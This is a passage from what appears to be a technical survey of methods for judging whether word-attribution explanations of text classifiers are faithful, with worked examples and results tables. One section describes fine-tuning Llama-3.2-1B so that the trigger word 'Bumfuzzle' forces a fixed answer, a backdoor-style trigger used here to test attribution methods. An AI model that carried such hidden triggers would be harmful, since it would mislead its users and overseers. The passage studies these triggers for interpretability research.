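Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer, so it allows a direct comparison of plausibility and faithfulness. These are the results for film reviews, where "agreement" is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if every marked word outscores every unmarked one:

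| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights matched the human marks best, and LIME barely beat random scores. The order was reversed on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are deleted. The two measures disagreed even more on articles about medical trials, where attention agreed with the human marks far better than chance (0.506 against 0.014), but deleting the high-attention words barely changed the output. That classifier did its task poorly, which makes the result harder to interpret. LIME came first on both measures, however, when the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another.

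Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the sizes of the scores and not only their order:

infidelity = average over I of [ Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here f is the model's output, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. If the changes are deletions, Iᵢ is 1 for a deleted word and 0 for every other word. The sum is then the total score of the deleted words, and the measure compares it with the actual fall in the output. A lower value means the explanation is more faithful.

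The choice of deletions largely decides which method wins, as the "luxury" and "husband" scores show:

| Scores for "luxury" and "husband" | Infidelity, deleting one word at a time | Infidelity, deleting both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0.30 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| LIME: 0.267 and 0.167 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Shapley: 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues proved in general that the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity depends on how the test changes the input. Leave-one-out scores are best when the test removes single features, the gradient when it makes tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values when it removes random subsets of features with the weights used in KernelSHAP. A reported result that SHAP had the lowest infidelity may therefore reflect little more than which deletions the test used.

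The same paper defines sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Researchers usually want this to be low. But a method that gave the same scores to every text would have a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a text consists of three words, A, B and C, and the classifier responds to them as follows:

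| Words in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| C alone | 0.55 |
| A, B or both | 0.90 |
| C with A, B or both | 0.95 |

A and B are substitutes. Either one adds 0.40 to the score, and adding the other changes nothing. This might happen if "husband" and "anniversary" were each enough to suggest an invented family trip. C always adds 0.05, and the full text scores 0.95.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
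|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| C | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 |
| A and C | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |

If the explanation may name only one word, A is better than C on sufficiency, because A alone nearly reproduces the full score. C is better on comprehensiveness, because deleting A has no effect while B is still there. The conflict remains if the explanation may name two words, because "A and B" is clearly best on comprehensiveness and "A and C" is best on sufficiency.

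Whether leave-one-out or Shapley values have lower infidelity depends on which words the test deletes. Leave-one-out gives words A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while their Shapley values are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05. Leave-one-out does better when the test deletes one word at a time, with an infidelity of 0 compared with 0.027 for Shapley values, but Shapley values do better when it deletes all three together, with 0 compared with 0.16.

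Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests which erase words assume that parts of the input contribute independently. A and B violate that assumption, and a long review with many hints of the same kind probably does too.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts can arise even when the model behaves normally. In their four-feature example, adding a feature never lowers the score, yet each of these three measures ranks a different explanation of the same output first. They also rewrite eight published measures in a common notation and trace the disagreements to three choices.

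Whether an explanation is faithful depends partly on what we take it to claim. If it names a word, it could mean that the classifier's output depends on that word, or that the word is enough to produce the output. If it gives a list of numbers, they could predict how far the output will fall when each word is removed, or they could only rank the words.

Faithfulness metrics also differ in which comparisons they use to test an explanation. Comprehensiveness compares the classifier's output on the full text with its output when the chosen words are removed, and sufficiency compares it with the output on the chosen words alone. Infidelity uses whatever distribution of changes to the text the researcher specifies.

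The researcher must also decide how to combine the comparisons into one number. Infidelity averages the squared errors, while faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the predicted changes and the actual ones. Doubling every score in a perfect explanation would leave the correlation perfect, but the infidelity would no longer be zero.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "be accurate about the model" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation should be accurate about. They reject two other diagnoses of why faithfulness measures disagree. The measures don't express rival concepts of faithfulness, since all of them check an explanation against the model's outputs. They also aren't noisy readings of a single quantity, because each calculates a different quantity exactly, so more careful measurement would not make them agree. Jacovi and Goldberg had already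 argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and they would rather know on which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the specification. Their case study is the notice of the principal reasons that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, computed against the profile of an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, independently. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late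 payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had a wrong figure for credit use, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking the factors in the notice by what changing each one alone would do also fails. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, as with A and B, then changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. They conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone near the threshold for approval, but doesn't settle how to treat factors that interact.

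The same argument applies to text detectors. A writer who wants to contest a result needs to know about both A and B, because if the explanation named only A, the writer would remove A and the score would stay at 0.95. A developer who worries that one irrelevant word can trigger the label "fake" should look at sufficiency, which shows that A alone is enough. So a claim that a model relies on a word is incomplete without a comparison, since this classifier relies on A only when B is missing.

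Accepting several measures lets researchers pick the one on which their method does best. Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to publish their specification and their reasons for it, which would at least make such picking easier to spot.

### Texts unlike any in the training data

All these measures run the classifier on altered texts, as LIME and SHAP do, and many of those texts are ungrammatical. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier that learned from ordinary sentences was not trained on such fragments, so its output for them may mislead. The problem arises both when a method computes an explanation and when a researcher tests it. For example, testing sufficiency at the 1 per cent cut leaves only three words of a 300-word review.

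Sufficiency scores can be hard to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and found a sufficiency of −0.154, which means the classifier was more confident with only the words LIME chose than with the whole passage. The omitted words may have been evidence for the other answer, or the classifier may react erratically to fragments, and the measure can't show which.

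*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much deletion disturbs BERT classifiers on three tasks. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The texts that LIME generates, which lack about half their tokens, lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. This suggests that the objection is much weaker against leave-one-out than against LIME. But the results don't show how much of LIME's larger drop comes from the strangeness of its texts. Removing half the words also removes evidence, so accuracy would fall even for a classifier that handled fragments perfectly.

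#### Fluent replacements

One reply is to replace words instead of deleting them, so that the altered text still reads naturally. Kim and colleagues proposed a version called input marginalization in 2020. It masks a word, uses BERT to generate substitutes, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each. The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average, both converted to log-odds.

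Pham and colleagues found a flaw in the design. BERT's suggested replacements for a word include the word itself, which often gets nearly all the probability. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The method therefore almost always replaces "hot" with itself, so the word's score is close to zero for any classifier. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even when the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer, which they did three times.

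In a hypothetical case, BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.98, and any other word would cut the classifier's output from 0.90 to 0.10. The average output is then 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884. On the probability scale, the word would score only 0.90 − 0.884 = 0.016, although the output depends on it almost entirely. Predictable words are common, as BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49, 60 and 65 per cent of the time on the three tasks.

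Kim and colleagues reported that their method beat leave-one-out. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it to the test, which replaced high-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, just as the method does. When the test deleted the words instead, the ranking reversed and leave-one-out, which also deletes words, came first. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias towards methods that alter texts the way the measure does. This bias may explain some of LIME's success in the film-review results above, since LIME and comprehensiveness both delete words.

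To avoid the bias, Pham and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from every training text, trained new classifiers on the remaining text so that fragments would be familiar to them, and measured the loss in accuracy. When a tenth of the words were deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent to 74.6 with leave-one-out, 76.2 with input marginalization and 89.2 with random deletion. At higher rates of deletion, leave-one-out and input marginalization did not differ reliably. These results show that the deleted words carried information about the label, but retraining tests a new model, and the original classifier may have used other words.

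Replacing words worked better where many words change at once. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's altered texts, the resulting scores did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though they agreed no more closely with human highlights.

LIME-LLM, the method of Mihaila and colleagues, develops this idea with a much stronger language model. For each explanation, it creates 20 altered texts by keeping some words and having the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments) fill in the others. It instructs the model to preserve the original label in half of the texts and to push the other half towards a different label. As in LIME, it then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs to get the word scores.

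The paper reports large gains in "local explanation fidelity". The figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is the value for a random ranking:

| Task | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

But these figures measure how well each method's scores pick out the words that human annotators had highlighted. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, that is a test of plausibility, and Mihaila and colleagues describe their primary objective as alignment with human rationales. The classifier had labelled all 150 test texts correctly, so its reasons may well overlap with a person's. But a model can also be right because of a shortcut, and a faithful explanation would then score badly on this test. The results do not establish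 that LIME-LLM is more faithful than LIME.

The method may also lean towards what people expect. It favours replacing words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and in the texts meant to change the label, the language model is not allowed to replace them with synonyms. This avoids the flaw that Pham and colleagues found, where a word is mostly replaced by itself. But if "terrible" becomes "great", the score compares the word with its opposite rather than with its absence, and the choice of opposite depends partly on how the language model represents the classes. Twenty texts are also few for estimating a separate coefficient for each word in a twenty-word sentence.

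Replacing removed words with fluent text causes a further problem when the classifier is a detector of machine-written text. If a language model fills the gaps in a student's essay, the detector's output may rise because the new words are machine-written, regardless of what the original words contributed. Deleting words without replacing them avoids this particular problem because it adds no new text.

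#### Testing on real data only

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating explanations without artificial inputs. They argue that a measure based on altered inputs relies on the same assumptions as the methods it is supposed to judge, much as Pham and colleagues found for deletion. Their test measures how accurately someone can recover the model's outputs on real data from the top-scoring features alone.

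The test was developed for tables of data, such as patients' glucose levels and blood pressure. It would be harder to apply to text, since few reviews share the same important words. It avoids unnatural texts by measuring a word's association with the output instead of the model's reliance on the word, which is a weakness when arguing from scores to strategies. Suppose "my" appears in nearly every review that contains "husband", and the detector uses only "husband". Then "my" predicts the detector's output almost as well, and an explanation that named "my" would pass the test even though the model ignores the word. Deleting "my" would reveal this, because the output would not change.

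#### Models that know what a missing word is

A developer can instead train the model on text with gaps, so that it learns to handle them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a model that generates text. Training replaces each token in a passage with a mask token, with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, and the model learns to restore the originals. It therefore learns to treat a mask as missing information, however many tokens are masked. BERT's initial training includes far fewer masks, and a detector fine-tuned on complete reviews gets no practice at classifying texts with gaps. The developer of a detector could most easily add masks during fine-tuning, an approach that Madsen and colleagues credit to work from 2024.

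They split faithfulness into two conditions. Validity requires that the altered inputs be of a kind the model met in training. Agreement requires that the change in output predicted from the scores match the observed change within a stated tolerance:

| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

Training a classifier on masked texts makes them valid inputs, so it answers the objection about unnatural texts better than fluent replacement does. But it requires being able to train the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing detector.

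Even when a model can process masked inputs, its word scores may not agree with its behavior. Steerling-8B's word scores are leave-one-out scores, with a mask in place of the missing token. For single masks they agree with the model automatically, because the score is the observed change. Suppose a classifier trained with masks responded to A, B and C as in the example. A and B would each score 0, so the scores would predict that masking both has no effect, but the output would fall by 0.40.

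## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Most measures of faithfulness alter a text and compare the change in the classifier's output with the word scores. Researchers can also train a classifier so that they know which words it relies on, compute word scores for it, and check whether those words score highest. Because the answer is fixed in advance, this tests whether a high score means that the classifier relies on a word.

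The four conflicting scores for "eastwood" show why it is hard to judge explanations without knowing the right one. Bastings and colleagues imagine a developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain people's names with good or bad reviews, but can't tell whether these scores support the suspicion. The methods may disagree partly because only some of them give signed scores. The L2 gradient, which is unsigned, ranked the name highest, while gradient times input and LIME, which are signed, ranked it lowest. A name that pushed strongly towards the other class could produce that pattern. But integrated gradients is also signed, and it ranked the name in the middle. Nobody knows how this classifier used "eastwood", so the four scores can't be checked.

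### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues therefore planted the answer themselves:

1. They invented tokens, such as #0 and #1, that occur nowhere in the original data.
2. They copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and let the tokens fix the label, whatever the rest of the text was about. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. They trained one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
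4. They ran both on test texts that all contained the planted tokens.

The BERT classifiers trained with the planted tokens got at least 99.7 per cent of these test texts right on every dataset. Those trained without them got 50 per cent, which is chance. So the ordinary words in these texts don't predict the label, and a classifier that is almost always right must be using the planted tokens. Training with the tokens hardly changed accuracy on unaltered texts. Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it establishes what the classifier relies on, which human highlights alone cannot do.

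The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut, which are simple rules that a model learns from its training data and that fail when the data change. In the one-word version, the token #0 indicates one class and #1 the other. In the word-in-context version, #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is present. In the ordered-pair version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also added single tokens to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone was uninformative.

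The two-token versions imitate a fault that earlier studies had found in BERT classifiers of film reviews, which largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Neither the "3" by itself nor the same words in another order means anything.

For each text, the researchers took as many top-scoring tokens as the shortcut has and counted what share of them were planted. They call this precision. These are the BERT results on single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity:

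| Dataset and shortcut | Gradient, L2 | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, one word | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST2, word in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, one word | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, word in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
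| Toxicity, one word | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, word in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The L2 gradient reached a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of the nine tests. In 71 per cent of the SST2 sentences, integrated gradients with a zero baseline missed the one word that decided the label, although the method satisfies more mathematical conditions than the plain gradient does. LIME was close to perfect on single words, but its precision fell to 0.59 for a word in context in the toxicity data, about what a method would score if it usually found one of the two planted tokens and missed the other. A developer who saw only #0 highlighted would wrongly conclude that the classifier treats #0 alone as a sign of toxicity.

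The best method depended on the model. On LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, the L2 gradient's precision was only about 0.5 in six of the nine tests. Gradient times input, which did badly on BERT, found every one-word shortcut in the LSTMs, but its precision dropped to 0.35 for a word in context in the long reviews. Even a small change to the method, averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking their L2 norm, cut precision on BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Each figure comes from one trained model and one run, so small differences in the table mean little. The test also doesn't penalize L2 scores for having no sign, but describing how fake reviews are written requires knowing whether a word pushes the prediction toward fake or genuine.

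### Weaker shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, but *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) did, in a similar set-up using Yelp reviews with planted words that went with particular star ratings. In 100 test reviews, the planted words had large positive SHAP values for the top rating and large negative ones for the bottom rating, as they should. When the researchers weakened the link between word and rating, the values shrank. These results are encouraging, but they compare the average score of planted words with the average score of other words, so they don't show how often a planted word would rank first in a single review.

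A token that decides the label every time is also an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead. They edited a few dozen of about 25,000 film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews was 84 per cent with the original names and 54 per cent with the name of the actor from the negative reviews swapped in. When they appeared in 1 per cent, the classifier misclassified every review in which the name pointed to the wrong class.

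Eshuijs and colleagues then took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the "bad" actor's name in each, and a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two sets of scores better than integrated gradients did. They ignored the sign of each score, so the result concerns only whether the name affected the prediction, not in which direction. Both this study and the planted-token tests favour LIME over integrated gradients, for different models and different kinds of shortcut.

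### Networks with a known design

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks by hand, so they know the whole calculation and not just the decisive input. When the network only adds up weighted features, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all recover the right scores almost exactly, but their scores differ once features interact.

One of these networks has features that cancel each other. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output, and a switch cancels that 1. With both present, the output is 0, the same as with neither.

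| Source of the scores | Feature | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's answer | +1 | −1 |
| Exact Shapley values | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues get their answer by removing the switch first, which raises the output from 0 to 1, and then the feature, which returns it to 0. Shapley values average over both orders. The feature adds 1 if it is added first and nothing if the switch is already on, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Integrated gradients assigns zero to both because they cancel in the hand-built network, leaving no gradient to measure.

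The zeros are a failure because someone who saw them would think that neither feature had done anything. The Shapley values are "wrong" only because the benchmark fixed an order of removal. So when features interact, the right score depends on the definition used, even if the network is fully understood, and part of each method's error comes from defining the score differently from the benchmark. KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.470 in this test, compared with 0.055 for a method that samples removal orders at random. Both estimate the same Shapley values, so most of KernelSHAP's error must have come from its estimation rather than from the difference in definition.

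The same benchmark includes a test on a small modern language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer with one particular Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They then measured roughly what share of the positive scores fell on that word.

| Method | Share for the trigger, strongly trained model | Share for the trigger, mildly trained model |
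|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, did best, but the test suits it. When one word decides the output, only removing that word changes it. If each prompt had contained "Bumfuzzle" twice, either copy could have substituted for the other, like A and B in the earlier example, and leave-one-out would probably have given both a score near zero.

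The Shapley figure of 0.669 for the trigger is more puzzling. If the model responded only to the trigger, adding other words would never change the output, and the trigger would get all the credit even from a small sample of the orders in which words can be added. The lower figure suggests that other words did affect the output when many words were missing from the prompt. The same seems true of the mildly trained model, which also gave the right answer whenever the trigger was present, yet every method spread most of the credit over other words. Perfect accuracy on the planted rule shows that the trigger is decisive in complete prompts, but the model may still respond to other words in the altered prompts that these methods use.

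This kind of fine-tuning also produces an unusual model. The strongly trained version solved 8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 50 per cent for the mildly trained one.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model instead of words. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts these features from the model's internal activity. The test uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit, and checks whether the features that the edit changed get higher SHAP scores than randomly chosen ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. The reference answers are not fully reliable, because the model's sentiment reading moved in the expected direction for only 70 per cent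 of the insertions and 77 per cent of the removals. But SHAP did worse on removals even though their reference answers were more reliable, so errors in those answers alone don't explain the failure.

### A word added after training

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse the design in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* by planting a word that the classifier should *not* rely on. They trained TinyBERT, a two-layer relative of BERT, to put a sentence in class 1 if it contained "apple" or "banana". At test time only, they inserted "peach" into 95 per cent of the class 1 sentences, so the word was correlated with the output but the classifier could not have learned the correlation. If an explanation highlights "peach", they argue that it was worked out backwards from the output, which they call explanatory inversion.

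They measure this with a score that combines R, how closely changes in a word's score follow changes in the output, with F, how well the scores match the effect of removing each word:

inversion = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

A higher inversion percentage is worse. When "peach" was present, inversion rose from 60.9% to 70.8% for SHAP and from 62.3% to 68.0% for integrated gradients, but only from 58.0% to 58.5% for LIME.

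There are good reasons to doubt the interpretation. LIME and SHAP normally use only altered versions of the sentence they explain, so their scores don't depend on how often "peach" accompanies class 1 elsewhere in the test set. Apart from sampling error, a high score for "peach" means that removing the word changed the classifier's output. A classifier trained to spot two fruits might well respond to a third, and the high score would then be faithful. Tan and colleagues state that the insertion leaves predictions unaffected "by design", but training without "peach" doesn't ensure this, and the probability can shift even when the predicted class stays the same.

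R is also an odd measure, because a method does worse on it when its scores change with the output, as faithful scores should. For the tabular data, the researchers also compared the scores with the features that truly mattered, and agreement fell, typically by a few percentage points. They report no such comparison for the text classifier. The experiment would be much more informative if they also reported how much the classifier's output changes when only the word "peach" is removed.

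### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

Experiments like these cover particular models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves a general result about methods that are complete and linear (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024).

Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Gradients and leave-one-out lack completeness, and LIME in general does too.

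The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. Someone whose essay a detector has labelled machine-written might ask whether using slightly fewer pronouns would help. Suppose the essay has a pronoun rate of 0.10, the baseline is 0.05, and the detector uses no other feature. Here are four possible detectors, with the probability of "machine-written" at each rate:

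| Detector | Rate 0.05 (baseline) | Rate 0.09 | Rate 0.10 (the essay) | Rate 0.11 | Score for pronoun rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0 |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the detector's output at 0.10 minus its output at 0.05. The pronoun rate therefore gets the same score for detectors A, B and C, although using fewer pronouns would help the writer with A, hurt with B and make no difference with C. For detector D, which behaves exactly like A around the essay, the score is zero. Linearity extends the argument to detectors with many features, because the pronoun rate must get the same score as before if the detector ignores all the other features.

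Researchers sometimes draw conclusions that attribution scores don't support. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome.

The formal statement is about guessing. Suppose a person uses the score to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Take the chance of a correct decision for the least favourable rising model, and add the same chance for the least favourable falling one. The theorem says that this sum cannot exceed 1, and a coin toss already achieves 1. It needs three conditions:

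- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the text in question. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for features with more than a few separate values.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range that the person is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich family of functions, including ones made of straight pieces like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

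The theorem is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce shapes like B or D, so it does not show that SHAP scores are no better than chance for a particular trained detector. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the experiments used text. The theorem also doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and it doesn't make SHAP scores false. A score of +0.20 for detector B correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but does not answer a question about small changes.

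For text detectors, the theorem applies most directly to measured features such as pronoun rate or average sentence length. It doesn't cover a token whose only two values are present and masked, because masking the token takes it directly to the baseline. But a similar problem exists for tokens. In the earlier example with the substitutes A and B, word A had a Shapley value of 0.20, but deleting it changed nothing while B remained. In a model that just added 0.20 for word A, the word would have the same Shapley value, but deleting it would lower the output by 0.20.

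Direct queries avoid the problem because they measure the quantity in question. To find out whether fewer pronouns would help, the writer can run the detector on versions with slightly fewer pronouns, and what it would do at a distant baseline is then irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many queries this takes. The test is to try n random values of the feature within a distance δ and declare that the feature matters if any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

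1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 0.6, and five queries are enough for 92 per cent. Far more queries are needed if several features may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. One query shows how deleting a single word changes the output, so no attribution method is needed for that.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

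Queries and planted tokens are limited because both require someone to specify which shortcut to look for. Bastings and colleagues knew that #0 was in the text and only had to look up its rank. A developer with an ordinary fake-review detector has a list of word scores and doesn't know whether any of the words is a shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained one classifier to estimate age from hand X-rays, using data in which a hospital tag appeared on every image from children before puberty. They accepted a model as relying on the tag only if adding the tag to other images changed the prediction to the pre-puberty group more than 85 per cent of the time. For comparison, they trained clean models whose predictions changed in this way less than 10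 per cent of the time.

For tagged images, the explanations of tag-reliant models highlighted the tag. Their similarity to a map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score near 0. Explanations of clean models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a bright patch on the tag was weak evidence that the model used it. When the planted signal was a blurred background, which the researchers class as non-visible, every method performed poorly.

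They also asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model that relied on a spurious signal, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. People who saw gradient-based heatmaps gave 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals. The heatmaps made them somewhat warier but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method that tests a model for concepts named in advance.

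Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain the relevant information but people can't see it. They trained 100 image classifiers with a planted artifact and 100 without, then trained another network to tell the two groups apart from their heatmaps alone. On classifiers not used in its training, the network was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the artifact, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This answers the claim that such explanations are uninformative, but the method is of little help to a developer who has one detector and no collection of sound and faulty ones to train on.

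Some of the same obstacles apply to text, although neither study used it and words are easier to name than patches of an image. A planted #0 looks out of place, as "Posting" did in the classifier of religious messages, but "my" or "husband" would arouse no suspicion because it looks like evidence about the reviewer. If the shortcut is a rule about length or word order, there may be no word to highlight. Rare shortcuts are also easy to miss. If a shortcut occurs in 0.3 per cent of texts, as the actors' names did in the training reviews, a developer who reads the explanations of 50 random texts has about a 14 per cent chance of seeing it. A global ranking covers more texts, but averaging lowers a rare word's score, as in the earlier example of "Sanitas".

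## Word scores and the model's internal computation

A developer may know exactly which words a fake-review detector relies on and still not know how it uses them. A claim about the mechanism has to identify intermediate quantities that the model computes and specify how they combine to produce the output. For example, a developer might claim that one internal number rises when a review describes a family trip, and that the last layer doubles this number and adds it to the score for "fake". That claim could be false even if the detector relies on exactly two words, "husband" and "anniversary". Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that LIME and SHAP scores are not enough to establish such a claim.

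### Different rules with the same scores

Three imaginary detectors check only for "husband" and "anniversary". One requires both words, one requires at least one of them, and one adds 0.5 for each. The table's scores are for a review that contains both words. The LIME row uses the same simple weights as the earlier "luxury" and "husband" example.

| | "Both" rule | "Either" rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
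| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one of the words | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| LIME score of each word | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Under the "both" rule, only the second word added changes the output, and under the "either" rule, only the first does, so each word's Shapley value is 1/2 under each rule. But deleting "husband" from the review lowers the output to 0 under the "both" rule and leaves it at 1 under the "either" rule.

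Leave-one-out and LIME can distinguish these three detectors, but not some others. A detector that ignored both words and called every review fake would also give leave-one-out scores of 0 and 0. With ten words, a detector can give a different output for each of the 1,024 combinations of present and absent words, and a list of ten scores can't record them all.

Even a complete record of the outputs would leave the mechanism open. Here are two ways to build the "both" rule:

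- A counting detector computes c, the number of the two words that are present, and outputs 1 if c = 2.
- A veto detector computes two numbers. The first, h, is 1 if "husband" is missing, and the second, a, is 1 if "anniversary" is missing. The output is 1 unless h or a is 1.

The two detectors give the same output for every possible review, so no method that only feeds in altered texts can tell them apart.

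### What interaction scores add

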